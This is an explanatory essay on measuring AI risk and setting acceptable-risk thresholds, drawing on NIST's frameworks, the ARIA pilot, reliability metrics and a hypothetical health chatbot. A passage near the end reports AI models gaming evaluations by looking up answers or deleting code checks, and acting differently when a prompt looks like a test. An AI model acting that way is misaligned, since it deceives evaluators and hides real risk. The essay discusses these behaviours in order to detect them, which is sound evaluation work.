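# Measuring AI Trustworthiness and Setting a Threshold of Acceptable Risk

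## What measurement can settle about AI risk and what it cannot

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to use if the harm it is likely to cause is no greater than the harm people are willing to accept. Establishing this requires measuring the likely harm and deciding how much harm is acceptable. Testers, statisticians and specialists in the field where the system will work can measure the likely harm, but their expertise cannot settle how much is acceptable. That question remains open for AI, which has no generally agreed numerical limit on risk, unlike aviation, nuclear power and chemical regulation.

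A hypothetical chatbot answers health questions. Testers could ask it many medical questions, have doctors grade the answers, and estimate how often users would be harmed by following bad advice. Even if everyone trusted the estimate, a patients' group and an understaffed hospital could still disagree about whether to allow the chatbot. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because they already agree about what the chatbot does.

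### Lowrance's distinction

William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a US National Academy of Sciences study, is the classic statement of this division. Davis (1976) wrote in *Public safety*, an editorial about the book in *Physics Today*, that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety and "can only measure or estimate risk". Once they have made the risks known, the public or its representatives must decide whether the product is safe, which means deciding whether its risks are acceptable.

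On this view, calling a ladder safe is a judgment about whether its risk is acceptable, so no instrument could detect safety the way a scale detects weight. An engineer who says a ladder is safe makes one claim about how often such ladders collapse and another about how often it is acceptable for them to collapse, and her training gives her special authority only on the first.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable still requires measurement. Davis gave the example of nuclear power in the 1970s. He wrote that policymakers could not judge its relative safety intelligently because nobody had complete risk-benefit analyses for nuclear power, coal and the other competing sources, and in some areas the basic physical and biological data did not exist. Better data would have shown how much death and illness each source caused, but policymakers would still have had to decide how to weigh a rare reactor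 accident against steady pollution from coal.

It is tempting to close that gap with arithmetic. Analysts often express the size of a risk as an expected value:

expected harm = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Suppose one machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance each year of injuring one person. Both have an expected 0.1 injuries a year. If only expected injuries mattered, anyone who accepted one machine would have to accept the other. Hansson, in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, objects that judging risks this way treats them as impersonal and ignores who bears the dangers and who gets the benefits. Most of us think it matters whether someone trying to make a fortune endangers himself or somebody else. Even if the expected value is the same in both cases, it does not follow that the risks are equally acceptable.

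Measuring risk also involves judgement, which makes the distinction between measuring risk and deciding whether it is acceptable less sharp. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, builds on Lowrance and defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. He treats acceptability as a social notion rather than a technical one. But he also denies that risk is an objective truth that only needs to be calculated, since estimates depend on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of a system's training data or how people will actually use it. A nuclear engineer's accident probability likewise depends on how people built the model and chose its inputs. The chatbot's testers must decide whether a week of needless worry is a harm before they can count harms.

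This objection seems right, and it means that risk estimates depend partly on people's choices about which harms to count and for whom. But estimating risk is still different from setting a limit on it. Once those choices are made, an estimate can be wrong, and two teams that count the same harm and get different totals can look for the mistake. Two regulators who set different limits may have made no mistake, because they may disagree only about how much risk to accept.

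### Six terms

The vocabulary for measuring AI trustworthiness and setting a threshold of acceptable risk comes partly from safety engineering and partly from metrology, the science of measurement. A parent running a bath for a baby uses all of the same concepts without naming them.

| Term | Meaning | In the baby's bath |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to people or to things they value | A scald |
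| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely a scald is, and how bad it would be |
| Measurand | The exact quantity that a measurement has to determine | The temperature of the water where the baby will sit, at the moment the baby goes in |
| Measurement uncertainty | The range of values that the measurand could reasonably have, given the result | The thermometer shows 37 °C, and the water could be anywhere from 36 to 38 °C |
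| Threshold | A stated limit; a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept | No hotter than 38 °C, because above that the parent finds the chance of a scald too high |
| Assurance | Evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system meets a stated requirement | The parent has checked the thermometer against another one, stirred the water and taken the reading last |

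A thermometer can measure the temperature of a baby's bath as 37°C, but the parent's limit of 38°C depends on how they weigh a scald against a cold and unhappy baby.

Harm is the most disputed of the six when the subject is AI. According to Habli, safety engineers traditionally used the term for physical damage, mostly to human health and then to property, and more recently added damage to psychological health and the environment. Some writers on AI extend the term to discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli does not insist on calling all of these safety problems, but he wants safety engineers to consider them where they are relevant to the causes of harm. The definition affects the measured risk, because a team that counts only injuries can report a low risk for a chatbot that leaks its users' diagnoses.

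Assurance matters because people can only be more or less confident, never certain, that a system is free of unacceptable risk. Habli recommends setting out the grounds for that confidence in a safety case, a structured argument whose evidence and assumptions outsiders can inspect.

### What NIST is

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, does much of the US government's work on measuring AI risk. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It is the nation's measurement laboratory, and its staff develop test methods, reference data and technical standards for fields from chemistry to cybersecurity. They have evaluated automated fingerprint identification since the 1960s and have since evaluated face and speaker recognition as well.

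NIST has no general power to regulate. Tabassi, the head of its trustworthy AI programme, called it a "non-regulatory agency" in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to Congress. She said it relies on partnerships with the public and private sectors. A limit in a NIST guideline would bind nobody until a legislature, a regulator or a contract required compliance.

Tabassi also made a version of Lowrance's point in her testimony to the committee. She said that accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine whether deploying a system is warranted, because people must balance accuracy against the harm that errors could do. Tolerance for error drops as the potential impact rises, but accuracy tests do not determine how far it should drop.

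NIST also houses the government's centre for testing advanced AI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff that the centre would stay within NIST. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "super intelligence" (SI) the federal government's term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST therefore uses "SI" in recent titles, such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

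CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also works with other NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards. Its published duties cover testing, guidance and coordination, but not deciding how much risk the public should accept.

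### The AI Risk Management Framework

The institute's main document on the subject is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and organisations use it voluntarily. NIST wrote it for every sector and every kind of AI system. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which would mean roughly the following for the health chatbot:

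- valid and reliable: the advice is correct, and stays correct for the people who actually use the chatbot;
- safe: using it does not endanger anyone's life or health;
- secure and resilient: attackers cannot corrupt it, and it copes with unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: users can get information about the system and its answers, and somebody answers for its errors;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it arrived at a recommendation and what the recommendation means;
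- privacy-enhanced: users keep control over what they reveal about their health;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the advice does not serve one group well and another badly, and people with disabilities can use it too.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It also warns that improving the characteristics one at a time does not guarantee a trustworthy system, because strengthening one can weaken another. A technique that protects privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and that loss can then affect fairness. Testers can detect and measure such a tradeoff, but NIST writes that how to resolve it depends on the values involved in the context.

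In 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, a risk can lie dormant early in a system's life and grow later, and opaque systems are harder to assess. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know how the original developer measured risk. It is also hard to find a human baseline for systems that replace human work, since people and machines do the same task differently. NIST concludes that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, so a developer who has found no evidence of harm because no good test exists has learned very little about the risk.

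NIST leaves the decision about how much risk is acceptable to the users of its framework. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. A risk threshold is that tolerance written down as a limit. NIST says organisations should follow any regulations or professional guidelines that already cover the matter. If there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but the framework gives no number or formula for what is reasonable. For the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, NIST likewise says people should use their judgement to choose both the metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics".

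The framework sets out outcomes for organisations to achieve. Under MAP 1.5, an organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerances. Under MEASURE 2.6, it demonstrates that a system is safe and that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after precautions, does not exceed those tolerances. Two companies could therefore sell the same health chatbot, one tolerating ten times as many harmful answers as the other, and both could meet the tolerance part of MEASURE 2.6.

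Letting each organisation set its own risk tolerance is defensible. Acceptable risk depends heavily on the use, as NIST says, and no single figure could sensibly cover both film recommendations and drug doses. A voluntary document for all sectors is a poor place to set one. But the organisation choosing the tolerance is often not the party that bears the risk. NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities. Habli argues that those people, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, need a meaningful part in the decision. The framework calls for consulting affected communities during assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so even the amount of consultation depends on how much risk the organisation is willing to accept.

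NIST comes closest to setting a limit of its own in a passage on unacceptable risk. NIST says development and deployment should stop safely if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. The passage gives no probability at which a catastrophic risk counts as present, so two careful readers could reach opposite answers about the same system. NIST also acknowledges that until people settle how to specify risk tolerances for AI, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts.

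NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) leaves the choice of risk tolerance to each organisation. A new version could change this, but none had appeared by early December 2026, although NIST had posted a notice on the framework's home page in mid-2026 that a revision was under way. In a note added to the online *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST explains that the White House directed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions do not concern risk tolerance.

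Setting a risk limit that people could check and enforce takes several steps, and their order matters. Someone has to decide what to measure, make sure that the test measures it, and use the results to estimate harm in the world. That estimate can then be compared with a threshold, which people have to choose. They can draw on the experience of older industries, but they also face some obstacles peculiar to AI. After that, a developer has to show that its system stays within the threshold, and a body with the necessary authority has to enforce it.

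## Deciding what to measure

The word "safe" is too vague to measure, so before testers test a system, they have to say which harm they mean, who could suffer it, under what conditions people use the system, which event they will count, and in what unit. These choices define the measurand, which is the quantity being measured.

Suppose the hypothetical health chatbot has 5 million users, who hold 10 million health conversations with it each year. In 1% of those conversations, or 100,000, somebody describes an emergency. The developer could get from "safe" to a measurand in five steps:

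1. Harm: death or lasting injury because somebody with an emergency gets care too late. The chatbot could also recommend a wrong dose or leak a diagnosis, but those harms need measurands of their own.
2. People: everyone whose symptoms a user describes. Counting only account holders would leave out a baby whose father types in her symptoms at 3 a.m.
3. Conditions of use: the finished product, answering the messages that people really send, with their misspellings and missing details.
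4. Event: a conversation that describes an emergency and in which the chatbot fails to advise urgent care. A transcript does not show whether somebody later died, so testers count an earlier event that it does show.
5. Unit: a share of all emergency conversations.

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, so the resulting quantity is the under-triage rate:

under-triage rate = emergency conversations without advice to seek urgent care ÷ all emergency conversations

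Each percentage point represents 1,000 conversations a year. If the developer divided those 1,000 by all 10 million conversations instead, the rate would be 0.01%, and the product would sound much safer.

The definition still leaves some questions open. Doctors have to agree on what counts as an emergency, and somebody has to decide whether "go to hospital if it gets worse" counts as advising urgent care. The developer should settle such questions before the test, because afterwards it will know which decision gives the better score.

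The developer also needs to measure the share of non-emergency conversations in which the chatbot advises urgent care. A chatbot that told every user to go to hospital would have an under-triage rate of 0%, but it would give the same advice in the 9.9 million conversations that described no emergency.

### Five kinds of measurand

The under-triage rate measures what the chatbot tends to do. Testers could measure four other kinds of thing, and the results can be good for one kind and bad for another.

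| Kind of measurand | An example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | The share of textbook heart attacks it recognises when a tester asks for a diagnosis |
| What it tends to do | The share of emergency conversations in which it advises urgent care without anyone asking whether to go |
| How well safeguards hold | The share of attempts to talk it out of its emergency warning that succeed |
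| How people use it | The share of users who leave out an important symptom, or who ignore the advice |
| What harm follows | Deaths and lasting injuries from delayed care |

A model that recognises every textbook heart attack may still recommend an antacid to a man who mentions a tight chest while asking about heartburn. Even if it tells him to call an ambulance, he may decide to wait until morning.

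NIST's online catalogue of ways to measure AI, the *Metrology Center*, has entries under several of these headings. The compliance rate is the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, which describes a tendency. The attack success rate for security is the percentage of hostile inputs that a system misclassifies, which describes how well defences work. Another entry compares people's accuracy at a task with and without a system's explanations, which concerns use.

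People mostly care about harm, but harm is the hardest of the five to measure before release. Measuring it requires data on medical outcomes and a comparison with what people would have done without the chatbot, which uplift studies try to provide. The under-triage rate is a compromise, because testers can measure it before anyone gets hurt and it is much more closely tied to injury than an exam score is.

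### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried to combine several kinds of evidence in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each was a chatbot built on a large language model and attempted one or more of three tasks.

The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary needs, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel task, represented the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods. NIST suggested that attackers might get the application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

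NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, engineers ran a fixed script of prompts to check what an application could do. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to break the guardrails, the rules about what an application must share and withhold. Field testers used the applications as an ordinary person might. These methods correspond roughly to capability, safeguards and use. None of them measured harm, because nobody had to act on the applications' answers, for example by eating the meals they suggested.

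Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues. The question of whether an application had violated a guardrail drew 964 answers:

| Answer | Count |
|---|---|
| Yes | 185 |
| No | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 |

The 185 "yes" answers, meaning that an application violated its guardrails, are 19% of all answers, 25% if the last row is excluded, and 29% of the clear yeses and noes. A separate, calibrated set of answers had 49 yeses and 218 noes, or 18% yes. NIST would have had to choose a denominator before reporting a single violation rate. That rate still would not describe ordinary use, because the dialogues included deliberate attacks. It would also combine two opposite failures, releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content, much as a health chatbot's error rate could combine missed emergencies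 with needless hospital visits.

NIST combined the annotators' labels with the testers' own impressions in a scoring tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below it. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk. The pilot scored only validity and reliability, one of the seven characteristics in NIST's framework. NIST published the following example scores, to which the last row adds a simple average:

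| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| NIST's top score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

In the method set out in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the top score is the highest of the three testing scores, and the scores at lower levels are means or medians. Meal Planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from model testing. Averaging the three scores instead would have given it 4.16.

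Using the maximum prevents a good result on a script from hiding a bad result under attack. But it also makes the top score depend on a single branch of the tree, even when there is little evidence for that branch. The script for Meal Planner had eight prompts, all about one Fourth of July cookout. Greenberg and colleagues point out that Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples and passed directly up the tree. They suggest that users may have missed problems that the annotators caught, that the model may struggle with scripted prompts, or that the script may not have resembled real meal planning. The score of 6.30 would be a useful warning under the first explanation, but mostly an artefact of the script under the third.

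The three top scores do not form a ranking either, because each belongs to a different application doing a different task. NIST calls comparisons between them "not meaningful". NIST had not yet carried measurement uncertainty through the tree, so it reported 6.30 without error bars, and it did not set a pass mark. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that the programme was not designed for oversight or certification. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

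### Averages and worst cases

The maximum at the top of ARIA's tree picks the worst of three averages. Most published AI tests report only an average, usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at what such a figure leaves out. They studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, and borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They split these into twelve metrics:

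| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs bring the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's success survives when tools fail, data formats change, or somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
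| Safety | How often the agent keeps the rules, and how severe its violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes shows why an average is not enough. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task equals 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, while another succeeds at each task in four runs out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has 0.36. The first agent's owner can avoid giving it the two tasks it cannot do, but the second agent might fail at any task.

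In March 2026, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented reliability results for 14 models to NIST. The current version of the results covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each agent five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. Overall reliability improved only a little over those 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Agents mostly coped when a tool broke down, but many still struggled when a request was reworded. That is worrying for a health chatbot, since frightened people do not use standard phrasing. The evidence is narrow, though, because the customer-service benchmark had only 26 usable tasks after an earlier check found errors in 24 of the original 50.

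Severity needs separate attention too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of the violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and the worst kind has 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits one of the worst kind in 1% of them. This is the expected-value problem that Hansson raised, now inside a test score. The scale also means that exposing customers' data can count for at most four times as much as a trivial slip. Rabanser and colleagues reduce the problem by publishing frequency and severity separately. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that an agent cannot make up for a rare disaster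 by being consistent about everything else.

A stricter test requires success every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers loses the credit. By that rule, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

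Small error rates add up quickly when every answer has to be right. A model with a 99% chance of success on each independent try would get sixteen in a row right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

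These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had already answered incorrectly. Misreading images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a chatbot that handles only text would face fewer of those errors. Human testers answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, but they tried only one question from each family, once, so nobody knows how many people would get sixteen out of sixteen.

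The decision at hand determines whether the chatbot's developer should report an average or a worst case. A health service that wants to know how many emergencies the chatbot will miss in a year needs the average, because it can multiply the under-triage rate by the year's 100,000 emergencies. But the average doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated in one condition. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 emergencies are strokes. A chatbot that misses every stroke and nothing else has an under-triage rate of 1%, and so does one that misses 1% of each kind of emergency. I would want both the overall rate and the rate for the worst-served condition, as well as the rate for the worst-served group of users, such as people writing in a second language.

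### Building a test for one use

NIST's latest guidance starts from the decision that an organisation has to make. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft that came out in August 2026 and was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's collective name for ways of checking AI systems. The draft contains no standard set of tests. It describes a method by which organisations can put together their own, and Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. A hospital that was considering the health chatbot might go through them like this:

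1. Articulate and organize. The hospital states what it needs to find out, for instance whether the chatbot would delay care for its patients.
2. Define and construct. It chooses the under-triage rate as a measurand and assembles the test. In NIST's terms, a test consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. One Event could be a session in which volunteers describe emergencies from a script.
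3. Apply and measure. It runs the test and collects the results.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for its decision, including what the test left out. If every volunteer was a fluent adult, the hospital has learned little about children or about patients who speak little English.

Marks, a risk consultant, points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer that knew the volunteers' script could train the chatbot to recognise only the emergencies in it, which would improve the chatbot's score without making patients safer.

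The method is flexible enough that the hospital and the developer could both follow all four stages and end up with different measurands. Nobody could then compare their results.

### One index or separate measures

A single index of trustworthiness would let buyers rank products and a regulator write one limit for all of them, but the basis for combining or even ordering qualities such as fairness and robustness can be weak, as *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) acknowledges. The paper does not argue that one number could capture everything. It describes current AI evaluation as a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and calls for shared definitions and scales so that a claim that one system is safer than another means the same thing in every laboratory, and so that engineers can use the results in established methods of risk analysis.

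NIST staff wrote in a workshop draft, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), that they did not believe a single meaningful metric for all of AI was possible, because how much each part of trustworthiness matters depends on where people use the system. Privacy might deserve more weight in a chatbot for sexual health than in one that explains how to treat a sprained ankle. Anyone who fixed the weights for both would be presenting a value judgement as a measurement.

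Scoring trees have a similar limit. Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as lower than another only if it is no higher at any point, and they compare only trees with the same structure and the same methods of summarising. If one chatbot misses fewer emergencies and another leaks fewer diagnoses, neither chatbot's tree is lower than the other's. A weighted index would still rank one chatbot first, but which one would depend on the weights.

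Separate measures for each use are therefore a better basis for a limit on risk, provided that everyone testing a given use shares the same definitions. Perrier's complaint is a strong argument for that condition. Testers should apply the same definition of an emergency and the same rule for what counts as urgent advice to any two health chatbots, even though a film recommender needs neither. An index can still help an organisation decide where to look first, as long as its component scores are published too. But it makes a poor limit, because no one can work out from a score of 6.30 out of 10 how many people might get hurt. A limit on the under-triage rate is more concrete, since each percentage point represents 1,000 emergencies a year in which the chatbot fails to send someone for urgent care.

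## Checking that a test measures what it claims, and how precisely

A limit on the under-triage rate protects patients only if the test result is close to the rate among the people who use the chatbot. The test may measure something else, or measure the right thing too imprecisely to act on. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman include both problems in their list of CAISI's open questions about measuring AI. They write that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, much less whether the measurements are valid. A hospital thinking of buying the health chatbot should ask first about three items on the list: construct validity, generalisation and baselines.

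### Validity, generalisation and baselines

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept testers say it measures. Even a good mathematics exam can have poor construct validity. Students take the AIME, an American contest, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test made of such questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

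A recent test of medical triage has a similar weakness. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 vignettes (short patient descriptions), each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. The tool under-triaged 33 of the 64 clear emergencies (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to an emergency department.

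Every prompt in that test required the tool to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department, without asking any questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points in a partial replication, and that the forced choice of a letter was a strong cause of failure in some cases. Patients at home do not ask for a letter, so the 51.6% partly measures the effect of the exam format. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that open conversation might have produced more hedged advice. Even with a gain of 6.4 points, many of the failures may be real.

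Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests. Scores on a test should correlate with scores on other tests of the same concept, and much less with scores on tests of different concepts. This is harder with language models. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size predicts scores so strongly that the usual statistical methods for estimating an underlying ability mostly recover size. Scores on two tests of "medical reasoning" may therefore correlate only because larger models do better on both.

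A result generalises if it holds outside the test. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom could use one of the models. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed.

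Exam scores did not predict this. The researchers tested the models on questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and models that scored above 80% sometimes had users who scored below 20%. Simulated users were not much better predictors, since they did better than people and their results correlated only weakly with people's. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. But a developer who wants to rely on exam scores or simulated patients would still need evidence that they have become better predictors.

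A system's score should be compared with a baseline. People using the models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, but a control group that could use anything else, usually an internet search, did about as badly. For identifying conditions, the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times higher. Without that group, the researchers could not have known whether the models were helping. The ChatGPT Health test has no comparison group. All 960 responses came from the tool itself, so the test can't show whether the same patients would have done better with a search engine or a nurse on the telephone.

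These weaknesses are common. Bean, Kearns and 27 other expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

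### How a score can mislead

Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading score if the model's training data include the test questions, a problem called contamination. The model can then recall answers that it could not have worked out, and its score is too high. For example, if the health chatbot's developer took its test emergencies from a textbook, the chatbot might have seen them in training. The usual sign of contamination is that the score falls when testers reword the questions or write new ones of the same difficulty. This sign is ambiguous because, as Kearns notes, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically for other reasons. A stronger sign would be a model doing much better on questions published before its training than on equally hard questions published afterwards.

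A model's score will be too low if testers make little effort to draw out what it can do, for instance by clarifying the instructions or giving it more time to reason. This is called weak elicitation. It would make a health chatbot look worse than it is, but it would make a model look safer than it is in a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. Testers have reason to suspect weak elicitation if a small change to the prompt raises the score a lot, or if their score is far below the developer's own.

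Too much tuning can also leave testers with a prompt that suits only the questions they tuned it on. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies, therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, most of the rest for tuning prompts, and roughly 20% to 30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final set while tuning. NAAIMES calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

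AI graders can also distort a score. Testers often use one language model to grade another, since doctors are expensive and slow. Suppose doctors would find 20 failures in 1,000 of the chatbot's emergency conversations. An AI grader that caught 15 of them, and wrongly marked 1% of the other 980 as failures, would report about 25 failures. Although it would agree with the doctors on 98.5% of conversations, about 10 of those 25 would be false alarms, and it would miss five real failures.

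NAAIMES recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. When failures are this rare, a representative sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two. Doctors should therefore also check every conversation the grader failed and a large sample of those it passed.

Some models cheat by using a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. For example, they may search for the answers online or delete the checks their code was supposed to pass. This cheating is often visible in the transcripts, though not in the final score. Testers can cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and use another model to scan the transcripts for shortcuts. CAISI staff described their own experience with such scanning in a December 2025 post on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. A count of detected cheating is a minimum, because scanners and human readers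 both miss cases, and it may not apply to a different task or model.

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A neat vignette with a full set of laboratory results looks more like an exam than like a message from a frightened parent. If the health chatbot is more careful with exam-like prompts, the test will understate its under-triage rate. Testers can check for this by sending the same request with and without such clues. They can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, and says measuring unspoken awareness is still an open line of research. Testers can therefore count how often models mention a test, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often models detect one.

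### What AI testing can borrow from metrology

Laboratories that measure physical things have had much longer than AI testers to deal with misleading results. NIST has sold peanut butter with certified amounts of some nutrients so that food laboratories can check their instruments. If a laboratory's measurements don't match the certified amounts, it knows it has a problem before it tests other food. AI testers have some rough equivalents of such reference materials.

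| In metrology | What it does | Nearest equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Gives laboratories a sample with known properties | A hidden set of test questions with answers that experts have checked |
| Calibration | Compares an instrument's readings with known values | Comparing an AI grader's verdicts with those of human experts |
| Traceability | Links a result to a common standard through a chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty | None for most tests; the chain usually stops at a panel of experts |
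| Comparison between laboratories | Shows whether different laboratories get the same result for the same thing | Separate teams running the same test on the same model |

NIST's new programme of hidden datasets, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), comes closest to supplying reference materials. According to its road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can submit data or models. Those that submit a dataset and a task learn how leading models perform on them, while developers that submit a model learn how it compares with others on the same data, with the same scoring. NIST keeps the data hidden so that no developer can train on them, and plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

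The programme is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The tests use different metrics, with no shared unit. NIST's *FAQs* also warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the three tests would help a hospital assess a health chatbot.

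Hidden tests also require trust, because a developer may not want to hand over a valuable model and a tester may not want to hand over secret questions. NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a different approach at Google DeepMind, which uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

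A test can have wrong answers in its key even if its questions are kept secret. A laboratory can measure the fat in peanut butter by several independent methods, but the correct response to a triage vignette depends on what doctors agree to call an emergency. The vignettes also have to resemble the cases that people bring. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, a development and validation study, describes a way to build them from the records of Germany's medical on-call service. A shared collection of such vignettes could become something like a reference material for triage.

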